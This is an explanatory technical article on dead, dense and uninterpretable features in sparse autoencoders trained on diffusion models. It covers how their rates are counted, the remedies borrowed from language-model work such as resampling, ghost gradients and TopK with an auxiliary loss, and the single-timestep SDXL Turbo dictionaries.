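# Dead, dense and uninterpretable features in sparse autoencoders trained on diffusion models

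## What dead, dense and uninterpretable features are, and how their rates are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to analyse the internal activity of a larger one. Each layer of the larger network holds long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The SAE rebuilds each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, a feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as sneakers or ceiling fans. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model this way. Since 2024, several groups have applied the method to diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

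Many of the features in such a dictionary can be useless. Some never fire (dead), some fire on a large share of all inputs (dense), and some fire on inputs with nothing recognisable in common (uninterpretable). In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of dead features in SAEs of identical architecture ranges from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the model under study. Comparing such percentages requires knowing what counts as one sample and how long a feature must go without firing before it counts as dead. These criteria differ by orders of magnitude between papers on image models.

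### How one image becomes thousands of samples

A diffusion model makes an image from noise, starting with a grid of random numbers. A network estimates the noise in the grid, a sampler removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the same network. Each pass is one timestep, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, typically runs for 50 timesteps. Coarse structure forms early and detail late, according to the summary of earlier work in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026). In the Stable Diffusion family, the grid is a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The prompt guides the denoising through cross-attention, which lets every position in the grid draw information from the prompt's words.

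Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, in which a down-sampling path shrinks the grid in stages, a bottleneck processes the smallest version, and an up-sampling path enlarges it again. Some of the blocks contain transformer layers. In each layer, self-attention shares information between positions, cross-attention brings in the prompt, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A diffusion transformer instead cuts the grid into patches and sends one vector per patch through a long stack of similar layers, all at the same resolution.

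Activations recorded at any point in either kind of network form a grid of vectors, one per position. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) recorded the updates (output minus input) made by four transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model distilled from Stable Diffusion XL to need only one to four timesteps. Each update is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, so one image gives 256 activation vectors per block at each timestep. With a single timestep and 1.5 million prompts, that came to 384 million vectors per block. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used a grid of the same size in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 but kept all 50 timesteps. One image then gives 12,800 vectors, and their 81,600 prompts give about a billion.

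Both papers train one dictionary on all of these vectors as if they were interchangeable samples, but the vectors are correlated across timesteps and carry information about their position. Yeung and colleagues found that a linear map can predict about two thirds of the variance of an activation vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the vector at the same position ten steps earlier. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a vector's place in the grid from the input to each of their blocks, and the classifiers were right between 95.6% and 99.4% of the time. A billion pooled vectors therefore hold far less information than a billion independent ones would, which matters a good deal for the counting below. *Revelio* (2024) avoids part of this problem by averaging over positions first, which leaves one vector per image and timestep but loses the information about where in the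 picture a feature fires.

### The autoencoder and its three faults

Write $x$ for an activation vector of length $d$. The SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $n$ feature activations, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

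The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in $z$ is how strongly that feature fires on this sample. The dictionary is usually larger than the vector because a network can store more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, as long as few of them occur together. For vectors of length 1,280, Surkov and colleagues use 5,120 features (an expansion factor of 4), and Cywiński and Deja use 20,480 (a factor of 16).

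Training minimises a loss with two parts, the reconstruction error and a price on activity:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Without the sparsity penalty, the SAE could use every feature on every sample, and nothing would push the features to specialise. Both diffusion papers replace this penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, or its batch-wise variant BatchTopK. They also add an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a training signal.

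A dead feature is one that has not fired over a stated number of samples. It takes up memory and training time but describes nothing, so a dictionary of 20,480 features with half of them dead has an effective size of 10,240. Dead features tend to stay dead, because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to $\hat{x}$ and its weights therefore receive no gradient from the reconstruction error.

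Features that rarely fire are also a problem, and their count is easily confused with the count of dead features. In the very wide autoencoders of *Towards Monosemanticity*, most features belong to what Anthropic researchers call an "ultralow density cluster". These features fire very rarely and have no obvious meaning. *Open source replication and commentary*, an independent replication, found the same cluster but no truly dead features. By a strict count, that dictionary has a dead rate of zero, but this doesn't make it useful.

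Dense features have the opposite trouble. A feature's activation density is the share of samples on which it fires, and a dense feature is one whose density lies far above that of most others. If a feature fires on nearly every position of nearly every image, its firing says next to nothing about any one of them. It also crowds out the rest. Under a TopK rule that fills all its places, the densities of all the features add up to $k$, so the average density is $k/n$. With $k = 10$ and 5,120 features that average is about 0.2%, and a single feature that is always on uses up as much of the budget as 512 average ones. An extreme case turned up in preliminary runs for *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), where a small set of features fired on every example and left the rest of the dictionary largely unused. (Confusingly, the paper's name for this is "dead"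 features. The two faults do often arrive together.)

An uninterpretable feature is alive, but the inputs that activate it have no common content according to a stated test. Users cannot name it, so they cannot look for it in an image or predict what switching it off will change. It still contributes to the reconstruction, so an SAE can explain most of the variance in a layer while a person understands much less of it.

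Whether a feature counts as uninterpretable depends on the test, and researchers use three kinds. They measure the similarity of the images that activate the feature most strongly, usually with CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. They have a vision-language model such as GPT-4o write a caption from those images, then check how well the caption fits images that activate the feature. They also add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, during generation and check whether the picture changes as expected.

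### How long a silence counts as death

Nobody can observe that a feature never fires, only that it did not fire over some window of samples, and researchers choose the length of that window. Surkov and colleagues and Cywiński and Deja both use 10 million samples. That figure comes from work on language models, where the samples are tokens (words or pieces of words). It appears in a training recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The weather-model paper uses 5 million samples, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses 1 million. Yeung and colleagues use 2,000 training examples, about eight batches.

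The two papers with the same window of 10 million samples count over different numbers of images, about 39,000 in the paper with 256 vectors per image and about 780 in the one with 12,800.

Suppose that a harp appears in 1 image out of 10,000, that the dictionary has a working harp feature, and that the training program reads the activations image by image. The feature looks dead whenever the window contains no harp. The chance of that is $(1 - 0.0001)^{39{,}000}$, or about 2%, for a window of 39,000 images and about 92% for a window of 780, even though the feature works equally well in both cases.

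Yeung and colleagues train on trajectories, each made by joining the activation vectors at one of 64 positions across six timesteps into one long vector. Each image therefore gives 64 examples, so their window of 2,000 examples covers about 31 images.

| Work | Window | Samples per image | Window in images | Chance that a healthy feature for a 1-in-10,000 concept looks dead (image by image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
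| Surkov and colleagues | 10 million vectors | 256 | about 39,000 | 2% |
| Cywiński and Deja | 10 million vectors | 12,800 | about 780 | 92% |
| Yeung and colleagues | 2,000 trajectories | 64 | about 31 | 99.7% |

Shuffling the samples before training changes these numbers, sometimes completely. Let $N$ be the window, $S$ the number of samples per image, $p$ the share of images with the concept, and $m$ the number of samples on which the feature fires in each such image. The chance of a false death is then roughly

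$$e^{-pN/S} \ \text{(image by image)}, \qquad e^{-pNm/S} \ \text{(fully shuffled)}.$$

Shuffling multiplies the exponent by $m$, because the samples from one harp picture no longer arrive together. With 50 timesteps, if the harp covers 20 positions at every timestep, $m$ is 1,000 and the chance drops from 92% to almost zero. If the feature fires at one position throughout all 50 timesteps, the chance is 2%, the same as with a single timestep. If it fires at only one position and one timestep, shuffling leaves the chance at 92%. Features for small details that matter only briefly during denoising are therefore most at risk of being miscounted.

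The shuffle also has to cover enough images. A buffer of a few hundred images mixes activations only within that set, which leaves the dead-feature count about the same. The training appendices of *One-Step is Enough* and *SAeUron* do not mention shuffling, so the percentages in the table are the pessimistic end of a range. An informal post on a one-layer language model, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, ranks shuffling last among five training choices, with the remark "not important?". But it judged those choices by how many features fire per sample and how well the language model still works on the reconstructed activations, not by the number of dead features. Text also has nothing like the 50 closely related vectors for the same spot in an image.

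How much this distorts a paper's results depends on its images. Cywiński and Deja's training prompts cover 20 objects, each with no style or in one of 50 styles, so any given style appears in about 1 image in 51. If the images are in random order, a run of 780 without that style is almost impossible, so the window is long enough for the concepts studied in the paper. If the same images were sorted by style, each style would fill a run of 1,600. A window of 780 could then fall within a single run, and features for all the other styles would look dead.

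Even with perfect shuffling, Yeung and colleagues' count would often mistake features for rare concepts for dead ones. If the harp fills the entire picture, 2,000 shuffled trajectories still have about an 82% chance of not including it. The window is long enough for a feature of average density, which fires about 26 times within it, since their main dictionary has 3,840 features with 50 active per trajectory on average. They use the count to select the features that receive the auxiliary loss, so wrongly counting a feature as dead only leads to some unneeded training. A dead rate reported from 2,000 examples would not be comparable to one from 10 million.

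### The density histogram, and where dense begins

A histogram of activation densities gives a fuller picture than any single rate. To make one, researchers run the trained SAE over a large set of samples, record the share of samples on which each feature fires, and plot how many features have each density. The horizontal axis has to be logarithmic because densities can range from about one in ten million up to 1, and on a linear axis nearly all the features would pile up at the left edge. A density of zero has no logarithm, so readers should check whether the plot shows dead features in a separate bar or omits them.

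In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the density histogram has a second hump far to the left, which is the ultralow density cluster. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a single hump, with the logarithm of the density following a roughly Gaussian curve. It also points out that densities much below $10^{-7}$ should be uncommon, because a feature that stays inactive for 10 million tokens, the paper's dead-feature window, starts to receive the auxiliary loss. The sample size also limits the densities a histogram can show, since a count over 500,000 samples cannot register a density between zero and two in a million.

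The mean of the histogram is nearly worthless as a check on dictionary health. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* presents the match between its mean density and $k/n = 32/4096$, about 0.8%, as confirmation of proper sparsity. The match does confirm that, but a dictionary with 32 features always on and 4,064 dead would have the same mean. The paper's plot is better evidence because it shows a smooth long tail without a large mass near zero.

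A smooth curve of this sort has no gap between ordinary and dense features, so any cut-off is a convention. A cut-off of 10%, for example, is 64 times the mean density in Cywiński and Deja's dictionaries, where 32 of 20,480 features are active on average. In the largest-$k$ dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues use for image editing, where 160 of 5,120 are active, it is only about three times the mean, and many ordinary features might exceed it. A dense rate should therefore be reported with its cut-off, and preferably with $k$ and $n$. Cywiński and Deja give no numeric cut-off, but they note that "very few features activate very frequently" and take this as a promising sign for interpretability.

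*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) weakens that inference. It compares the density of features with a score for how well a written description predicts where they fire, and finds no correlation. One of its clearest features, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fires on 159 of 500,000 samples, a density of 0.03%. This evidence comes from one SAE on a language model that reads X-rays, so it may not apply to image generators. The choice of window also matters, because a feature that rare has a slightly more than even chance of not firing in 2,000 randomly drawn samples, and would then be counted as dead.

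## Remedies taken over from language models, 2023–2024

A feature that has stopped firing rarely starts again by itself, because the gradient no longer reaches its weights. Write $p_i$ for the pre-activation of feature $i$ (the number its encoder computes before any rule sets it to zero) and $w_i$ for its row of encoder weights. The reconstruction error changes these weights only through the product

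$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\;\sigma'(p_i)\;(x - b_{\text{pre}}).$$

In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, so a negative $p_i$ gives $\sigma'(p_i) = 0$ and the whole product is zero. The decoder direction doesn't move either, since its gradient is proportional to $z_i$, which is also zero. Training therefore leaves the feature where it is, however useful its direction may be. Only the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which still receives gradients through the live features, can lift $p_i$ above zero, and it moves slowly.

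Language-model researchers tried several ways around this before the first diffusion dictionaries appeared, and they abandoned some of them within months.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The early dictionaries combined ReLU with the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of activation. If a sample contains an amount $a$ of a single feature whose direction has length one, training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The best activation is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, an amount of 3 gives an activation of 2.5 and an amount of 0.4 gives zero, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

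The penalty suppresses new features most. Early in training, a feature points in a more or less random direction, so its output seldom improves the reconstruction, and the penalty pushes it down whenever it fires. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan used this to explain the ultralow density cluster. On their account, these features never learned a useful direction, and the gradient drove most of their encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weights connect to a few neurons of the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The input from these neurons is nearly constant, so a weight of the right sign acts like an extra negative bias and keeps the feature mostly inactive.

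The same issue describes an attempt to fix shrinkage with a different penalty, $(A/B)\tanh(Bz)$. Near zero it has the same slope as an L1 penalty of strength $A$, but it flattens out for large $z$, so it does little to shrink strong activations. The new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance for the same number of active features, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers traced this to a larger number of dense features, the densest of which fired on over 10% of samples. Raising the penalty did not get rid of them, and the team set the idea aside without finding a good explanation.

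### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling them, which means finding them at intervals during training and pointing them at samples that the SAE reconstructs badly. Sam Marks's 2023 release of trained dictionaries, *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, copied this procedure, which it calls Anthropic's "wacky scheme". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also used resampling for its ReLU baselines, four times per run, with 12,500 or 25,000 training steps between rounds.

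Resampling is still in use. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a variant for dictionaries trained on language models. A run has 5,000 steps with 256 samples each, and the variant works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 steps, the program counts how often each feature fired over the last 256,000 samples. Fewer than five firings means dead.
2. For each dead feature, it takes the sample in the current batch with the largest reconstruction error.
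3. It sets the feature's decoder direction to that error vector, scaled to a standard length.
4. It copies this direction into the feature's encoder weights and sets the encoder bias to zero.
5. If more than 80% of all features are dead, it skips the resampling.

The error vector is what the live features failed to reconstruct, so the reset feature starts out pointing at something the dictionary lacks. As written, though, step 2 gives the same sample to every feature reset in the same round. In Mendoza-Smith's new architecture, each feature can use only a fixed subset of the coordinates, so the reset features still differ from one another. In an ordinary dictionary they would be identical. Drawing samples at random, with badly reconstructed ones more likely to be chosen, would avoid this.

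The appendix gives no reason for the 80% limit, but it may be that a batch has too few samples for that many dead features. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 80% is about 3,277, and a batch has only 256 samples to point them at, so about 13 features would share each sample even if the program spread them evenly. The limit switches the remedy off in the cases with the most dead features. Mendoza-Smith's own dictionaries were far below the limit by the end of training. In a standard SAE of this size, 0.6% of features failed to fire on 5,000 held-out tokens.

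Resetting the weights also leaves the optimiser with outdated gradient averages. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's update using running averages of that weight's past gradients and of their squares. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, both averages are close to zero, and with the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 the first update after the reset is about three times its normal size. Restarting Adam's averages and step count for the affected weights prevents this.

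Resampling can also disrupt live features. A reset feature starts firing immediately on samples that other features had already learned to reconstruct together. With ReLU, its output is added to a reconstruction that was learned without it. With TopK, it can take the place of a trained feature. Resampling can also erase useful features that are wrongly classed as dead. Mendoza-Smith's threshold corresponds to a density of about 2 in 100,000, so a good feature for something rarer than that loses its weights at the next round.

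### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton introduced ghost gradients, or "ghost grads", in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* as a replacement for the resampling in Bricken and colleagues' earlier paper, which they had both co-written. Some later papers give the wrong source or date. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* cites Bricken and colleagues for the method, and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) dates it to 2023.

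Their method doesn't reset anything. It adds a term to the loss that gives dead features a gradient:

1. The SAE reconstructs the sample as usual, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. A second pass uses only the dead features, here those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replaces ReLU with the exponential function.
3. The program scales the output of this pass to half the length of $e$ and measures how far it is from $e$.
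4. It rescales the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total.

The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so even a feature with a negative pre-activation receives a gradient. Since the output of the second pass has only half the norm of the error it should match, this gradient tends to push the pre-activations up.

SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features and often none. They did as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features, or better. The second pass roughly doubles the computation, but Anthropic researchers found that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% dead features even with resampling. At exactly 50%, a resampled dictionary of 100,000 features and a ghost-grads dictionary of 50,000 take about the same computation to train, and both end up with 50,000 live features. Above 50%, ghost grads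 take less computation for the same number of live features.

By February 2024, Tom Conerly had reported that ghost grads were a big improvement for one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. He had also found a bug that marked every feature as dead for the first steps of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) listed earlier interventions that no longer helped meaningfully after other changes to the training process.

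The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a new training recipe that uses neither resampling nor ghost grads. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially reads the same direction that it writes. The sparsity penalty rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gives features some time to find a useful direction before the full penalty applies. With this setup, under 1% of features were dead at the end of training, by the 10-million-sample criterion. The team had not tested every change separately, so each one's contribution is unclear.

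The recipe worked for dictionaries of up to a few million features, but less well for larger ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites a 2024 Anthropic dictionary with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive, a dead rate of about 65%.

### TopK and the auxiliary loss

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, dropped the L1 penalty altogether. Its encoder is

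$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. To check for shrinkage, the OpenAI researchers took trained SAEs, fixed which features fired on each sample, and adjusted the activations to give the best reconstruction. In the ReLU models the activations went up on average, as one would expect if the penalty had held them down. In the TopK models they showed no such bias.

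But TopK adds a second way for features to die. A feature can have a positive pre-activation on many samples but never be among the $k$ largest. It then has no effect on the output and receives no gradient, as if ReLU had set it to zero.

The auxiliary loss, AuxK, takes up the idea behind ghost grads. It picks the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error that the live features left. The full loss is

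$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x},$$

with $\alpha$ usually $1/32$ and $k_{\text{aux}}$ usually 512. Because the pre-activations of the dead features are already available from the main pass, AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training, where ghost grads had doubled it.

To see which features this helps, suppose $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ is $(4, 2, 3)$, the dictionary has six features, and $k = 2$. Features E and F have not fired for longer than the window, so they count as dead.

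| Feature | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | Status | Gradient from the main loss | Gradient from AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3.5 | live, kept | yes | not needed |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | live, kept | yes | not needed |
| C | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | live, outside the top 2 | none | none |
| D | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.5 | live, negative here | none | none |
| E | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | dead | none | yes |
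| F | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −2.0 | dead | none | none |

TopK keeps A and B, which reconstruct $(3.5, 1.5, 0)$. The error is $e = (0.5, 0.5, 3)$, with a squared length of 9.5. Almost all of it lies along the third coordinate, the direction of E, but E gets no gradient from the main loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to each of A's and B's activations is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, so the next gradient step raises both.

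With $k_{\text{aux}} = 2$, AuxK selects E and F. OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU, which turns F's −2 into zero, so $\hat{e} = (0, 0, 0.5)$. The derivative of the auxiliary term with respect to E's activation is $-2 \times 2.5 = -5$, and multiplying by $1/32$ gives about −0.16. One step of plain gradient descent changes a pre-activation by the size of the derivative times the learning rate times the squared length of $(4, 2, 3)$, which is 29. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pre-activations of A and B rise by 0.29 and E's rises by 0.045.

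That is slow, but the changes accumulate. If training repeated the same sample and updated only the encoder weights, A and B would settle at 4 and 2 within a few steps, and E would overtake B after about 50. TopK would then keep A and E, and the squared error would fall from 9 to 5. E would be alive again and learning from the main loss.

None of this helps F. In 2026, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* found the same division in real training, where AuxK speeds up the revival of features that lose the TopK competition but not of features whose pre-activations are always negative. Ghost grads would have given F a small gradient, because the exponential they use has a value and slope of about 0.14 at −2.

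The AuxK loss applies only to dead features, so it does not help those that fire rarely but still count as live. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a similar loss for these underused features.

### How well AuxK worked

With no countermeasures, the OpenAI researchers saw up to 90% dead features in tests on GPT-2, using 2 million features and $k = 32$. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features trained on the much larger GPT-4, 7% were dead, or more than a million features, again measured over a window of 10 million tokens. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and dictionary sizes differ. The large dictionary used AuxK and also began with its encoder equal to the transposed decoder, as in Anthropic's April recipe. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the combination of these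 two changes.

A less prominent result in the same paper also qualifies the case for AuxK. On GPT-2, the older method, ReLU with resampling, left about as few dead features as TopK, or fewer. The stronger arguments for TopK at that scale were its better reconstruction and direct control over sparsity.

Later users have kept the auxiliary loss but varied its settings. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which trains on embeddings of scientific abstracts, uses the standard weight of $1/32$, sets $k_{\text{aux}}$ to $2k$, and counts a feature as dead if it doesn't fire during a full pass through the data. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 0.1 as an example weight, about three times the usual value. The OpenAI researchers had found that training was not very sensitive to these settings.

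The number of features active per input, $k$, seems to matter more. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings*, dead features appeared only in the sparsest models, with $k = 16$, and all of them had revived by the end of training. When $k$ is small, fewer features can activate on each input, so it makes sense that more of them would never activate.

### BatchTopK

TopK activates exactly $k$ features for every sample, whether it shows a blank patch of sky or a crowded street. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and suggested constraining only the average number of active features. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda did this later in 2024 with BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ samples.

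Suppose the sample from the table shares a batch with a plainer one, whose two largest pre-activations are 0.9 and 0.4. TopK would keep 3.5 and 1.5 from the first sample and 0.9 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both samples, which are 3.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9. Feature C, at 1.0, is now kept and receives a gradient, but feature E, at 0.5, is still dropped. The plainer sample keeps only one feature.

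BatchTopK distributes the same total number of active features more sensibly across samples but doesn't revive dead ones, so its users generally add AuxK. Even with both, features can remain dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains SAEs on artificial data, counts dead features over a window of 1 million samples and finds that their number rises when only about 15 features are active per sample, despite the auxiliary loss. These features still fire occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive over that window. The paper attributes this to training having settled into a poor solution. If so, a longer window would lower the reported dead rate without improving the dictionary.

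### What diffusion researchers adopted

The first SAEs for diffusion models came after most of these remedies had been developed for language models, and they used TopK or BatchTopK with an auxiliary loss from the start. We have not yet found a diffusion SAE trained with resampling.

AuxK was probably a better choice than resampling for images. If the window for counting a feature as dead covers only a few hundred images, resampling could overwrite a working feature for a rare object such as a harp. AuxK would mostly leave that feature unchanged, because its pre-activation should be low or negative on images without harps, and the ReLU then blocks the auxiliary gradient.

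## Autoencoders trained on a single timestep of a U-Net, from 2024

If all the activation vectors come from one timestep, the dictionary doesn't need features that only track how far denoising has progressed. SDXL Turbo suits this approach because it can make a whole image in one step. Surkov and colleagues first posted their dictionaries for it in October 2024 and published the paper at NeurIPS in 2025. They report no dead features. Other groups have trained SAEs on single timesteps of other models but say much less about how many of their features work.

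### The SDXL Turbo dictionaries

Eleven transformer blocks in the model's U-Net use cross-attention to bring in the prompt. To choose which ones to study, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and looked at how the images for five prompts changed. Four blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects. Removing the update of down.2.1, in the down-sampling path, changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. In the up-sampling path, up.0.0 seems to add local detail, and up.0.1 most of the colour and texture. The effect of mid.0, in the bottleneck, was hard to describe.

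Each block has its own SAEs, and each SAE handles all 256 positions in the grid. The encoder uses TopK and starts out tied to the decoder. The auxiliary loss has the usual weight of $1/32$, but $k_{\text{aux}} = 256$, half the usual value. With 4,096 vectors per batch, one pass through the 384 million vectors takes about 94,000 training steps. The 10-million-vector window for counting dead features covers about 2,400 steps.

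The team varied $k$ while keeping the dictionary at 5,120 features, then varied the dictionary size while keeping $k$ at 10. They found no dead features at the end of training with any of these settings.

This result is weaker than it sounds because a feature counts as live if it fires even once in 10 million samples. With $k = 10$ and 5,120 features, a feature of average density fires about 19,500 times. The dictionaries could therefore still contain a cluster of ultralow density features, and the paper doesn't include a density histogram, which would show it.

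The paper's closest figure to a density measurement comes from a random baseline for another test. On average, a down.2.1 feature was active somewhere in 6% of images and covered more than a tenth of the picture in only 0.3%, so the typical feature is far from dense. But the baseline uses a sample of 100, and the 6% has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a few dense features among the 5,120.

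A live feature may not mean anything either. The last feature in the mid.0 dictionary activates strongly on images from prompts about a Thor comic book, a camera and a truck carrying bikes. These prompts have no obvious common subject, though the images may share something that isn't in the prompts. Other mid.0 features activate on a particular part of the picture, such as the image border or the lower right of a face.

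### Reconstruction and its effect on the image

The table gives the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in a block's updates that the SAE reconstructs.

| $k$ | Features | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
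| 20 | 640 | 69.9% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

At $k = 10$, going from 640 to 5,120 features adds 7 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that many of the extra features are useful, which the dead-feature count doesn't measure. Doubling $k$ helps about as much as making the dictionary eight times larger. For mid.0, 640 features with $k = 20$ do slightly better than 5,120 features with $k = 10$.

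To see what the missing variance does to the image, Surkov and colleagues generated images for 100 random prompts and replaced one block's update with its SAE reconstruction. They measured the difference from the original image with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activity of an image-recognition network, where zero means no difference. They also added up the changes in each pixel's red, green and blue values, which can come to at most 765. These are the results for the dictionaries with 5,120 features:

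| Block | LPIPS, $k=5$ | LPIPS, $k=10$ | LPIPS, $k=20$ | Mean pixel change, $k=10$ | Median pixel change, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.219 | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| mid.0 | 0.185 | 0.163 | 0.133 | 44.0 | 21.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| up.0.1 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.110 | 39.8 | 24.8 |

The block with the best reconstruction, down.2.1, also has the largest change in the image, so a high explained variance doesn't guarantee that the picture stays the same. The large change makes sense if the block determines the composition, since a small error there can move or reshape an object and then passes through all the later blocks. The mean pixel change is well above the median, so the changes are concentrated in parts of the image.

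The team calls these deviations minor but keeps them out of its editing experiments. It edits an image by adding a feature's direction to the block's original update or subtracting it. It never replaces the update with the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE failed to capture is preserved.

### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues then applied the one-step dictionaries, without retraining, to SDXL Turbo with four steps and the original SDXL with 20. They used the dictionaries they consider their best, with 5,120 features and $k = 160$, and measured explained variance on 100 generated images. Explained variance stayed high throughout denoising in both models, although the paper shows the values only as curves.

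This is an easier test than one at $k = 10$ would be, because 160 features can be used to reconstruct each vector of 1,280 numbers. It also doesn't count dead features. Some features that fire in the one-step setting may be inactive at most of SDXL's 20 steps, and the explained variance could still be high because other features compensate.

A second measurement is the cosine similarity between feature activations at consecutive steps, which is 1 when the same features fire in the same proportions. The set of active features stabilizes quickly and then overlaps heavily from one step to the next for most of the process. This fits Yeung and colleagues' finding that activations at one timestep in Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict much of the later ones.

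Even when neighbouring steps have similar active features, small changes can add up over a run. For example, if the similarity is 0.95 at each of the 19 transitions in a 20-step run, and each change is independent of the earlier ones, the similarity between the first and last steps is $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38. The paper compares only consecutive steps, so we can't tell from its results how many features stay active from beginning to end.

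Editing experiments provide more direct evidence that the features carry over. In one benchmark, the researchers generated images from two similar prompts, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes, and transferred features from one generation to the other. They used the one-step dictionaries on four-step SDXL Turbo, with 20 to 47 image pairs for each of nine types of edit. For the same amount of change to the image, transferring SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt than transferring individual neurons or copying the raw activations. The exception was deleting objects, which often moved elsewhere in the image instead.

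The original SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which means that at each step it runs once with the prompt and once without, then amplifies the difference between the two results. Adding the same feature to both runs hardly changes this difference, so the two runs had to be treated differently. A tiger-texture feature added to both had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked when it was added only to the run with the prompt. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

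In the 25-step version, edits that start later preserve more of the original picture, and up.0.1 features start to affect the image later than down.2.1 features. A feature can therefore exist at many timesteps but influence the image at only some of them.

One step is enough to learn features for the whole process, possibly because one-step SDXL Turbo has to generate the whole image in a single pass. The researchers suggest that it settles composition in earlier blocks and colour and style in later ones, much as a multi-step model does over time. If so, the training data would already cover the different stages of image generation, spread across blocks.

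### Separate dictionaries for each timestep

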